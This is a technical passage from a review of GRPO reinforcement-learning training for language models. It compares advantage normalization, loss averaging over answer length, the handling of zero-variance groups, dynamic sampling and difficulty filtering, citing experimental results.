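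The benefit of dividing by the group's σ disappeared in a larger run. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 256 MATH problems, 68% of which it could already solve, and measured accuracy on those same problems. Final accuracy was 86.1% without division, 85.9% with the group's σ and 85.4% with the batch's σ, each with a spread of 0.6 points across seeds. IS-GRPO reached 87.1%, probably because it stopped drawing prompts that the model had already mastered. On a harder training set, dividing by the group's σ scored about six points higher than no division on a held-out competition benchmark, but that was a single run.

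They attribute the tie to how few prompts still produced mixed groups and how similar those prompts were in difficulty. They also point out that in a mixed group of eight, 1/σ is always between 2.0 and 3.0. Dividing by σ can therefore change the relative weight of two prompts by at most a factor of 1.5. Adam-family optimizers, which rescale gradients by their recent size, largely cancel any factor that all prompts share.

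### Overconfidence when outcomes are random

The division clearly does harm on one kind of task. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability q of an event that either happens or doesn't. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so log q if the event happened and log(1 − q) if it did not. A model earns the highest average reward by stating the true probability.

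The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate between 0 and 1. The model was a table of adjustable preferences over 99 possible answers, from 0.01 to 0.99. After training with GRPO, it settled on 0.01 for categories with a true rate below one half and 0.99 for those above. In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a feature of a cell, and the outcomes came from a large laboratory dataset. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

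| Method | Calibration error, artificial | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, artificial | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Accuracy barely moved because it depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below one half, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

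The overconfidence comes from dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that the true rate is 0.8, that the model's answers already cluster around 0.8, and that all the answers in a group are scored against the same outcome. When the event happens, which it does 80% of the time, higher answers earn slightly more, and the reward rises with slope 1/0.8 = 1.25. When it doesn't happen, lower answers earn more, with the steeper slope 1/0.2 = 5. Without the division, the upward and downward pulls balance on average, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the answers stay where they are. The standard deviation is proportional to the slope, so dividing by it makes the two pulls equally strong per group. Since 80% of groups then pull the answers up and only 20% pull them down, the answers rise, and the imbalance persists as they do.

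In the experiment, dividing by σ distorted the balance between two possible outcomes of the same prompt. This effect is narrower than weighting by prompt difficulty because it requires σ to depend on the outcome. On a math problem with a fixed answer and rewards of 1 and 0, the division changes the size of a prompt's expected update but not its direction, so the experiment gives no evidence that GRPO makes models overconfident in mathematics. It does give a strong reason to drop the division when training on forecasts, experimental results or anything else where the same question can turn out either way.

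### One divisor for the whole batch

Leaving out the division makes the advantages depend on the scale of the reward, a practical drawback that *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out. Switching from a judge that scores from 0 to 1 to one that scores from 0 to 10 would make every advantage ten times as large. The paper therefore divides by the batch's standard deviation, which removes this dependence and adds no weighting by difficulty.

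In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retested common reinforcement-learning techniques in a single codebase, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They recommend subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the batch's standard deviation. This normalization and averaging the loss over tokens were enough for a simple method to beat GRPO's average score on six mathematics benchmarks. They also found that skipping the division by the standard deviation made training more stable and effective on easy data, where most groups are nearly unanimous. Ge and colleagues saw the opposite on easy GSM8K problems, though with different models and a different baseline for comparison.

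The choice of mean matters more than the choice of divisor. Some methods take both the mean and the divisor from the batch instead of the group, so answers to easy prompts tend to get positive advantages and answers to hard prompts negative ones. The expected direction of the update hardly changes, but the update is noisier because answers are no longer compared only with others to the same prompt. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports that, on a document-retrieval task, subtracting the batch's mean let query difficulty dominate the advantages, and training had a negligible effect. Subtracting the group's mean and applying a fixed scale worked best on that task, while dividing by the group's σ amplified sampling noise.

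A compromise is to share one standard deviation among prompts of similar difficulty. *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization* does this for models that answer questions about images, estimating difficulty from the image's visual complexity and the model's confidence. A group whose responses nearly all earn the same reward is then no longer divided by its own very small standard deviation. The method still weights difficulty levels differently, but more smoothly.

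### Dividing by the mean

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing by the group's mean reward, a method it calls MaxRL. Its starting point is that a classifier's training normally maximizes the logarithm of the probability of the right label, and that reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong answers could aim for the same thing. The logarithm has a series expansion:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

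Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent answers are all wrong, so 1 − (1 − p)^k is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one is right. The gradient of log p is therefore the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, plus a third that of pass@3, and so on. Training on the success rate p keeps only the first term. The later terms matter mainly for hard prompts, where a second or third attempt adds a lot to the chance of success.

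Rejection sampling's update from a group of G answers is an unbiased estimate of the first G terms. MaxRL reduces noise by subtracting the average gradient of all the answers as a baseline. This gives GRPO's formula with the mean reward in place of σ. Because the trainer skips groups with no correct answer, MaxRL's update estimates G − 1 terms instead of G.

In a group of eight with one correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of +7 and each wrong one gets −1. *ANCORA* (2026), a method in which a model learns from questions that it sets itself, uses this rule and notes that it multiplies the weight of a lone success by eight. The value of a unit of improvement is

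$$c(p) = \frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}$$

With G = 8, MaxRL's weight is 6.0 at p = 0.05, 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 1.05 at p = 0.95, so improvement on the hard prompt gets about three times as much weight as improvement on the one at p = 0.5. GRPO's ratio for the same group size is only 1.33, and it gives very easy prompts the same extra weight as very hard ones. MaxRL's ratio also rises with the group size, approaching the ratio of 10 that the logarithm gives.

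When only one of a group's eight attempts succeeds, the squared advantages sum to 56 under MaxRL and 8 under GRPO, so the group adds roughly seven times as much noise variance to the batch under MaxRL.

The experiments favor MaxRL, most clearly when training is long. On a maze task with a million different mazes, a small model trained with MaxRL on 4 rollouts per prompt did better than one trained without division on 128 rollouts per prompt. On GSM8K, a 360-million-parameter model improved more slowly at first with MaxRL than with the other methods. GRPO and the undivided method peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them at around 30. With Qwen3 base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-answer accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. Its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons.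 With a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to get one.

These results show that strongly favoring hard prompts can help, but they don't show that the logarithm is the best choice. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) places MaxRL in a family of objectives that weight improvements in a prompt's success rate p by p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives the plain success rate, γ = 1 gives the logarithm, and larger values favor hard prompts even more. The paper shows mathematically that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, how readily each prompt's success rate responds to training, and the noise in the estimate. A developer who cares about single-answer accuracy after a short run may do better with γ below 1. MaxRL also assumes rewards of 1 and 0. With graded scores, shifting the scale's zero point by adding a constant to every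 score would change the group mean and therefore the prompts' weights.

### How much the choice matters

Davis and Recht see no general reason to rescale the plain success rate. They expect the best choice to vary by task, since all the rescalings lead to closely related objectives.

Several direct comparisons support them. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, compared dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, dividing them by the minibatch's, and not dividing them. It found no significant difference in benchmark performance or in the growth of answer length, and Mistral chose the minibatch version.

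Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran a similar test on OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, with GSM8K problems, groups of eight and 80 training steps. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on two seeds, and standard GRPO reached 0.526 on the only seed reported for 80 steps. Hou also tested three other variants: MaxRL, one that removed only the division by answer length, and one that reinforced only successful answers. Including Dr. GRPO, the four variants averaged between 0.497 and 0.537, while two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.002 to 0.018. Dr. GRPO's lead over standard GRPO is about the size of the spread between seeds.

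A run this short can rule out a large early effect but little else. MaxRL's benefit on GSM8K appeared only after dozens of passes through the data, whereas Hou's 80 steps of 32 questions cover less than half of the 6,400 training questions. In Hou's experiments, changing the prompt had a far larger effect than changing the divisor. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy before training from 0.08% to 18.3%, which also increased the share of groups the model could learn from.

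The original evidence for Dr. GRPO does not settle the matter either, because Liu and colleagues removed both the division by σ and the division of each answer's loss by its length. Their main experimental result was that Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same while making wrong answers much shorter, which is what one would expect from the change to length. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the difficulty weighting from σ does any harm.

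### Answer length as a second difficulty weight

How the trainer handles answer length also weights prompts by difficulty. An answer can have thousands of tokens, and the trainer has to combine their losses into one. GRPO averages the token losses within each answer, then averages over the answers. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, takes a single average over the tokens of all the answers. Dr. GRPO adds up the token losses and divides by a constant, such as the maximum answer length.

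Suppose an easy prompt gets answers of 1,000 tokens and a hard one gets answers of 8,000. The table compares their weights in the loss before the advantages are applied.

| How the trainer averages | One token, hard relative to easy | Whole prompt, hard relative to easy |
|---|---|---|
| Within each answer, then over answers | 1/8 | 1 |
| Over all tokens of the group | 1/8 | 1 |
| Over all tokens of the batch | 1 | 8 |
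| Sum divided by a constant | 1 | 8 |

The second and third rows are both called "token-level" averaging, so a developer has to read the code to know which one a training library uses. Within a single group, both methods weight each answer in proportion to its length.

Hard prompts tend to draw longer answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues trained the same models on easy, medium and hard sets of problems and found that they generated more tokens on the harder ones. Switching between the upper and lower rows of the table therefore shifts weight between easy and hard prompts. This shift can be much larger than the one from σ, which never exceeds a factor of 1.5 in groups of eight. An eightfold weight in the loss gives hard prompts more influence on both the direction of the update and its noise, but it doesn't produce eight times as much learning, because much of the gradient from a long answer is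 noise.

Averaging within each answer also effectively divides the answer's advantage by its length. As Liu and colleagues explain, a short correct answer then gets more reinforcement per token than a long correct one, and a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong one. This gives the model an incentive to make wrong answers longer, and the incentive is strongest on hard prompts, where most answers are wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that this accounts for part of the growth in answer length that others have read as a sign of deeper reasoning.

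Only the constant divisor matches the theory. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the gradient of the success rate contains a plain sum over tokens. The objectives in the previous section, such as the arcsine, hold exactly only with that sum. Dividing by each answer's length makes the update depend on how long the right and wrong answers are, so it is no longer the gradient of any function of p alone.

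The best choice in theory may not be the best in practice. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that averaging over tokens helped base models (models fresh from pretraining) but did little for models that had already been post-trained. Hou's variant that changed only the length rule performed within the same narrow range as the others.

### Small differences in graded rewards

With rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is at least 0.33. Graded rewards have no such minimum, so if a judge model scores answers on a continuous scale, the scores in a group can be almost identical. Dividing by their standard deviation then magnifies the small differences between them.

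If the judge scores four of eight answers at 0.90 and the other four at 0.91, the mean is 0.905 and each score is 0.005 away from it. The standard deviation is also 0.005, so dividing by it gives advantages of −1 and +1. A group with four scores of 0 and four of 1 has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, and gets the same advantages. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.005 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second, a hundredfold difference.

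The same happens with any pattern of scores. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies a different training method that uses the same normalization, gives the example of scores 0, 0, ε and 2ε. However small ε is, these scores normalize to the same values as 0, 0, 1 and 2. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with only two answers, the division keeps only which one scored higher.

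This is a problem when a difference of 0.01 doesn't reflect a real difference in quality. Suppose all eight answers are equally good, but the judge's scores vary by about 0.01, perhaps because of wording or length. The squared advantages still sum to eight, so the trainer makes a full-sized update toward whichever answers happened to score higher. If the judge consistently scores longer answers slightly higher, for example, dividing by the standard deviation turns that bias into a strong training signal on the prompts where the answers otherwise hardly differ.

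The standard deviation also indicates difficulty less reliably with graded rewards than with right-or-wrong rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards, a low standard deviation means that the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails, but with graded rewards it means only that the judge gave similar scores, which can happen on prompts of any difficulty. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the advantages on those prompts most, whether the answers are all excellent, all poor or all mediocre.

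*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Its rewards for writing and instruction-following combine a scored checklist, an overall grade and automatic checks of explicit requirements. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead also keeps advantages tiny for a group with tiny reward differences, as long as other groups in the batch differ more. This helps less late in training, when most groups may be nearly tied and the batch's standard deviation has become small.

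*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* suggests setting a minimum value for σ, which works at any stage. With a minimum of 0.05, the answers scored 0.90 and 0.91 get advantages of ±0.1 instead of ±1, while the group scored 0 and 1 keeps its ±1. To choose the minimum, a developer can have the judge score the same answers twice and see how much the scores differ.

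## Handling groups in which every answer gets the same reward

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero regardless of the divisor. The trainer has then used compute on G rollouts that provide no information about which answers to prefer.

### How often it happens

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability p and the trainer samples G answers independently. All of them are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G, so the probability of a zero-variance group is

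$$P(\text{zero variance}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The formula treats easy and hard prompts alike, so each row of the table covers one of each.

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 25% or 75% | 32% | 10% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 3.8% |
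| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 53% |

With groups of eight, half of a hard prompt's groups have zero variance when its success rate is 8.3%. For groups of size G, this threshold is 1 − 2^(−1/G), or roughly 0.69/G. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, treat it as a level below which GRPO stalls, and they describe a run that stalled. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model on worked solutions for 5.8 passes through the data, then trained it with GRPO. Its success rate on the test problems was 8.5% after 50 steps and 2.0% after 200. At 2.0%, 85% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers. Adding a KL penalty did not fix this. The model had started at about 18.7%, well above the threshold, so the threshold explains why recovery was hard but not why the decline began.

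A pool of prompts can produce more zero-variance groups than its average success rate suggests. If the model never solves half the prompts and solves the other half 80% of the time, the average success rate is 40%. With eight answers per group, a single prompt with a 40% success rate would produce a zero-variance group only 2% of the time, but this pool produces them 58% of the time. The probability of zero variance is a convex function of a prompt's success rate, so any spread in difficulty raises the share of these groups above what the average suggests.

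Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the success rates that Big-Math lists for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of prompts whose group has zero variance is 59% at G = 4, 44% at G = 8, 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. To check this, they drew groups of eight directly from the 64 recorded attempts at each problem and got 43%. They also say that 11.2% of the prompts would have zero variance at any group size, because Llama solved 4.0% of them in none of its 64 attempts and 7.2% in all of them. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because a prompt with a true success rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row about half the time. Some of the problems that Llama never solved would therefore yield a correct answer in a larger sample.

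The share of groups with identical rewards tends to rise during training. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight and found zero reward variance in 53.6% of groups early on, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. The likely cause is that the model masters more prompts, although these figures don't separate all-right groups from all-wrong ones. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share climbs toward 100%, but each prompt has its own parameter and nothing stops the model from mastering them all.

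A real model can later fail a prompt that it once solved in every attempt. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through three passes over its training prompts. Of the prompts that the model solved in every attempt on the second pass, it solved 81.2% in every attempt on the third. It failed at least once on the rest, so they could contribute to learning again. Groups in which every answer is wrong also persist. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) report that such groups made up 34% of all groups on average when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and 24% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

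### How the average changes the step size

The simplest policy is to leave zero-variance groups in the batch. Their effect then depends on how the trainer averages the loss. Suppose a batch has B groups, of which M have mixed rewards. If the trainer divides the summed loss by M, the part of the gradient that comes from rewards equals the mixed groups' average, whereas dividing by B shrinks it to M/B of that average. Dividing by M therefore gives an effective learning rate B/M times as high, which is 1.8 times when 44% of groups have zero variance and 2.6 times when 62% do.

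Under the first rule, the effective learning rate also drifts. In Yu and colleagues' run, the share of groups with mixed rewards fell from 46.4% to 38.2%, which would cut the reward part of the gradient by 18% if the contrasts stayed the same length. An Adam-family optimizer largely cancels a slow drift like this, but not a sudden change from one batch to the next.

Dividing by M makes updates noisier when few groups are mixed. If only 20 of 256 groups are mixed, the trainer still takes a full-sized step, but with nearly 13 times the noise variance of a batch in which all 256 are mixed. Dividing by B shrinks the step in proportion to the number of mixed groups, so it is safer when that number varies a lot between batches.

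Neither rule changes the relative weights of the prompts within a batch. Averaging over all the tokens in the batch favors prompts with long answers and also makes the step size depend on answer length. Failed answers that carry no signal still add tokens to the denominator, so long ones shrink the update more than short ones do.

### Regularizers still act on these groups

The KL penalty still applies to a zero-variance group that stays in the batch. If the model always solves a prompt, the penalty pulls it back toward the reference model, which may solve the prompt less often, and the reward term doesn't counteract this pull until a group includes a failure. If the model never solves a prompt, the penalty undoes changes caused by training on other prompts. An entropy bonus also still applies, and it flattens the token probabilities whether or not the answers are correct.

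Dropping the group removes both effects, so filtering also changes the balance between reward and regularization. Suppose 62% of groups have zero variance and the KL penalty's gradient is about equally large on all prompts. If the trainer drops those groups and averages over the rest, the reward gradient becomes 2.6 times as large while the penalty gradient stays about the same size. The result is close to lowering the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.0004. The optimizer can't cancel this change because it rescales the sum of the two terms, which leaves their ratio the same. An experiment that compares filtered and unfiltered training at a fixed KL coefficient therefore also varies the relative strength of the penalty, unless the coefficient is zero.

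### Dynamic sampling and its cost

DAPO doesn't settle for a smaller batch. Its *dynamic sampling* replaces the groups that it discards:

1. The trainer draws prompts from the pool, usually more than the batch needs.
2. The model answers each prompt G times, and the verifier scores the answers.
3. The trainer discards every prompt whose answers are all right or all wrong.
4. If too few prompts remain, the trainer draws more and repeats the previous two steps.
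5. Once the batch is full of mixed groups, the trainer updates the model.

*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trainer can identify the groups to discard only after generating them. If a fraction z of groups has zero variance, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − z) times as many rollouts on average. That is 1.8 times for the Big-Math prompts at G = 8 and 2.6 times at the 62% that Yu and colleagues measured late in training. In practice the number is higher, because the trainer draws prompts in blocks and doesn't use all of the last one.

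Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, counted 1.92 million rollouts for a DAPO run and 677,000 for the corresponding GRPO run, a factor of 2.8, but the DAPO run took only 1.55 times as long. Time grows less than the rollout count because the update takes the same time and large systems generate answers in parallel. When Kim and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, tripling the rollouts raised the generation time per step from 106 to 280 seconds and the total time per step from 248 to 453 seconds.

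DAPO's extra rollouts may not be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues counted how many rollouts each method needed to reach the same accuracy, which in most settings was the best GRPO achieved. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of 128, GRPO needed 16.0 million and DAPO needed 42.0 million. DAPO needed more than GRPO in all eight settings, and in two it never reached the target. However, their version of DAPO always sampled three times as many prompts as the batch needed. In a group of 128, the rewards are rarely all the same unless the prompt is very easy or very hard, so much of the surplus was probably usable groups that didn't fit in the batch. A version that stopped sampling once the batch was full would have used fewer rollouts.

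### Refilling at random leaves the shares alone

Dynamic sampling discards groups in which the model solved or failed the prompt every time, and refills the batch with other groups. The discarded groups had no reward gradient, and the replacements come from the same pool with the same mixture of difficulties, so dynamic sampling does not steer training toward prompts of medium difficulty.

Suppose the pool has N prompts. Let m(x) be the probability that prompt x produces a mixed group, and m̄ its average over the pool. A batch of B prompts without refilling contains an expected

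$$\frac{B}{N}\, m(x)$$

mixed groups from prompt x. With refilling, the trainer has to draw about B/m̄ prompts to fill the batch, so the expected number becomes

$$\frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{m(x)}{\bar{m}}$$

The factor 1/m̄ is the same for every prompt, so refilling does not change the prompts' expected shares of the update. In groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate produces a mixed group in 34% of draws and one with a 50% success rate does so in 99%, so the second appears about three times as often in the update, with or without refilling. Refilling restores the number of mixed groups, and with it the size or precision of the update.

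A refilled step is therefore nearly the same as an ordinary GRPO step on a batch 1/m̄ times as large, with the update averaged over the mixed groups. A fair comparison gives dynamic sampling and plain GRPO the same number of rollouts, not the same number of steps. The two methods can still diverge over a whole run, because a model that makes more progress per step also changes its success rates sooner.

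Filling a quota for each task does change the tasks' shares of the batch. As Yu and colleagues describe it, *MT-GRPO* uses a sampler that preserves the tasks' intended proportions, because zero-variance rates differ greatly between tasks. In a pool that is half mathematics and half code, where 20% of the mathematics groups and 80% of the code groups have zero variance, random refilling gives a batch that is 80% mathematics. A quota of one half each raises code from 20% to 50% of the batch, which quadruples the weight of a code prompt relative to a mathematics prompt. Filling 128 places for each subject also takes more prompts, about 800 compared with 512 for filling the same 256 places at random.

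Resampling the same prompt until its group is mixed shifts the shares even further, because it multiplies each prompt's weight by 1/m(x). In groups of eight, this triples the weight of a prompt with a 5% success rate and multiplies the weight of one at 1% by 13. The simulation by Bay and Yearick seems to work this way, since it samples a group for every prompt at every step and its DAPO version redraws the zero-variance groups. They report that DAPO raised the success rate of the hardest quarter of prompts faster than GRPO or Dr. GRPO did. This is the expected effect of redrawing groups for the same prompts, and it shouldn't carry over to a trainer that replaces those prompts with others.

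### Larger groups and extra attempts

Enlarging the group makes zero variance less likely, but yields fewer mixed groups from a fixed number of rollouts. On the Big-Math prompts, going from G = 8 to G = 64 lowers the share of zero-variance groups from 44% to 17%, but raises the number of rollouts needed per mixed group from about 14 to 77. Larger groups also shift weight toward very hard and very easy prompts, though only if the trainer divides by σ.

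AERO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, uses less compute by spending extra rollouts only on prompts where the first ones all failed. The model answers each prompt eight times. If all eight answers are wrong, it tries two more at a time until one is correct or the shared budget runs out. The share of prompts with no correct answer fell from 34% under GRPO to 26% under AERO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 24% to 18% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

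AERO then trains on a rescued prompt's one correct answer and a single wrong one. It also trims other groups with fewer than half their answers correct, keeping equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues present the trimming mainly as a way to save computation, but it also changes how heavily each prompt is weighted. A group with one correct answer in eight has σ = 0.33, while the trimmed pair has σ = 0.5, the same as an evenly split group. If the trainer averages the loss within each group, the contrast between correct and wrong answers gets the maximum weight for every rescued or trimmed prompt, however hard the prompt is. The estimate of that contrast is also noisier because it can rest on as few as two answers.

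### Creating a signal where rewards agree

Several methods give zero-variance groups a nonzero advantage. Bay and Yearick mention one that replaces the group mean with a constant. If the constant is 0.5, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5, so training on an all-wrong group of eight makes all eight answers less likely.

A constant baseline doesn't give the hardest prompts extra weight on average. The expected update still equals the gradient of the success rate, so prompts keep the relative weights they have under Dr. GRPO. All-wrong groups now contribute to the update, and mixed groups contribute correspondingly less. But the updates are noisier. For groups of eight at a 5% success rate, the squared advantages sum to 2 with the constant, while under Dr. GRPO their sum averages 0.33, a sixfold difference. As the success rate approaches zero, the expected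 update vanishes but the noise remains. Making one wrong answer less likely moves probability to all the others, and nearly all of those are also wrong when the model almost never solves the prompt.

AERO keeps the group mean for mixed groups but replaces it in zero-variance ones. It estimates the success rate as if the model had already made two attempts, one right and one wrong:

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{k+1}{G+2}$$

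A Bayesian estimate that starts with every success rate equally likely has a mean of 0.1 after eight wrong answers and 0.9 after eight right ones. Each wrong answer's reward of 0 is therefore 0.1 below the mean, and each right answer's reward of 1 is 0.1 above it. If the trainer also calculates the standard deviation σ from this mean, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 in both cases, and dividing by it gives advantages of −0.33 and +0.33.

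Unlike the constant, this signal comes on top of what the mixed groups already contribute, so it does change the shares. A group of G all-wrong answers with advantage −a has an expected update of a∇p/(1 − p), and an all-right group with advantage +a has a∇p/p. Weighting each by its probability gives an extra value per unit of p of

$$a\left[(1-p)^{G-1} + p^{G-1}\right]$$

With G = 8 and a = 0.33, this raises the value of improvement by about 9% at a success rate of 5% and by less than 1% at 50%. The effect is small, and it is larger at very low and very high success rates than in between.

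The measured benefit is also small. Adding only this estimate to GRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 31.8% to 32.2%. In Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, AERO scored 34.5% and GRPO 34.0%, a slightly larger gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). They also report that the estimate made gradients about 1.5 times as long, but added noise lengthens gradients too. AERO's clear advantage is speed. A step took 19 minutes instead of 34 because AERO trains on far fewer answers.

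Other methods take the learning signal from the model's token probabilities. According to Yu and colleagues, RL-ZVP builds nonzero advantages from the entropy at each token, which measures how uncertain the model was there. Their own method, EP-GRPO, uses how far each token's probability has moved from the reference model's. In an all-wrong group, it penalizes most strongly the tokens on which the model has become more confident. Both methods can treat tokens within an answer differently, which GRPO can't. But neither compares right answers with wrong ones when the group contains only one kind, so the policy-gradient argument doesn't guarantee that the update raises the success rate.

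The trainer can also add a hint or the opening lines of a known solution to the prompt so that some answers succeed. If this raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same reward falls from 92% to 6%. The three worked examples that Hou added to GSM8K prompts had a similar effect. The update then improves the model's performance with the hint, and the developer has to measure how much of that improvement carries over to the question without it. RE-GRPO, another method that Yu and colleagues describe, has a language model reflect on failed answers and repair them, and then trains on the repairs. This gives the model correct answers that it didn't find on its own, but it requires extra inference.

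### Does filtering make a better model?

Four comparisons on mathematics with 1.5-billion-parameter models had different results. The accuracies are averages over different benchmarks, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Comparison | Plain GRPO | Filtered and refilled | Cost of the filtered run | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues | 71.2% | 70.6% | 1.5 times the hours | None |
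| Zhang and colleagues | 34.0% | 34.1% | Same generation budget | Other parts of DAPO |
| Zhao and colleagues | 37.9% | 39.8% | 1.7 times the GPU hours | Other parts of DAPO |
| Wan and colleagues | 51.6% | 54.2% | 2.8 times the rollouts | Other parts of DAPO |

Only the top row isolates the effect of filtering. *Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with groups of 16 and a KL coefficient of 0.001, and changed only whether the trainer replaced zero-variance groups. Plain GRPO's lead of 0.6 points comes almost entirely from AIME problems, where it scored 61.3% and the filtered version scored 58.1%. On the other three benchmarks, the two were within 0.6 points. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint and have no error bars, so the safest reading is that filtering made no clear difference.

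The result also does not show that zero-variance groups are worth keeping. The best score in the same experiment, 74.0%, came from a version of GRPO that drew answers for the update with probability proportional to the size of their advantage divided by the square root of their length. Answers with zero advantage were therefore never selected, so this run also excluded zero-variance groups, but it did not generate replacements for them.

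In the two rows where filtering looks better, the filtered run also used more computation and included DAPO's other changes, such as a looser upper clipping limit. When Zhang and colleagues held the generation budget equal, the advantage disappeared at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, DAPO led by 0.6 points, and it led by 1.4 points on a set of coding problems. This fits the algebra, in which refilling only enlarges the effective batch.

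A larger effective batch may matter most when almost every group fails. Wan and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved under 1% of the test puzzles, but solved 58.2% after training with DAPO and 49.4% after training with GRPO. On geometry problems with diagrams, a 7-billion-parameter model initially solved a third of the problems and reached 44.0% with either method.

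*Buffer Matters* also reports a training collapse, which occurred in its own method, BAPO, rather than in plain GRPO. BAPO fills part of each batch with stored answers from earlier steps and lets the model that generates new answers lag behind the one in training. Wan and colleagues compared filters for the new answers on Qwen3-8B. Training was stable when the filter kept only mixed groups, but when it kept a random 60% of groups, gradient norms exploded and performance collapsed after 150 steps. Their plain GRPO runs kept every zero-variance group, and the one on mathematics with the 1.5-billion-parameter model oscillated early but still finished 2.7 points above its starting accuracy.

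Wan and colleagues blame the all-wrong groups, arguing that the model suppresses wrong answers without a correct one to move toward. The advantages can't cause this, because they are exactly zero in such a group. Their listed settings for the mathematics runs include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each with a coefficient of 0.001, and both would act on those groups. The random filter also discarded about 40% of the mixed groups, so there was less fresh signal to accompany the stored answers from older versions of the model. Mohri and colleagues had no stored answers, used a smaller model and larger groups, and kept every mixed group. Any of these differences could explain why one unfiltered run collapsed and the other did slightly better than its filtered counterpart. Repeating the 8-billion-parameter run with both regularizers switched off on zero-variance groups would show whether the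 regularizers caused the collapse.

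## Choosing which prompts to keep by difficulty

*Difficulty filtering* discards prompts that the model solves more often or less often than the developer wants, including some that could have contributed to learning. Dynamic sampling, by contrast, discards only groups that carry no reward signal. To filter by difficulty, the trainer, or a script that runs before it, samples n answers to each prompt and estimates the success rate as the fraction that are correct. It keeps the prompt if this estimate lies within a chosen band, such as 0.2 to 0.8. The developer has to choose the band, n, and how often to repeat the measurement.

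### How a cutoff changes a prompt's weight

GRPO already gives less weight to prompts near either extreme of success rate, and keeping only prompts within a band reduces that weight further. The table gives the average factor that multiplies a prompt's contrast in groups of 16 answers, relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate. The values are for a trainer that divides by σ and filters on the same 16 answers it learns from.

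| Success rate | No filter | Keep 0.3 to 0.7 | Keep 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.53 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |

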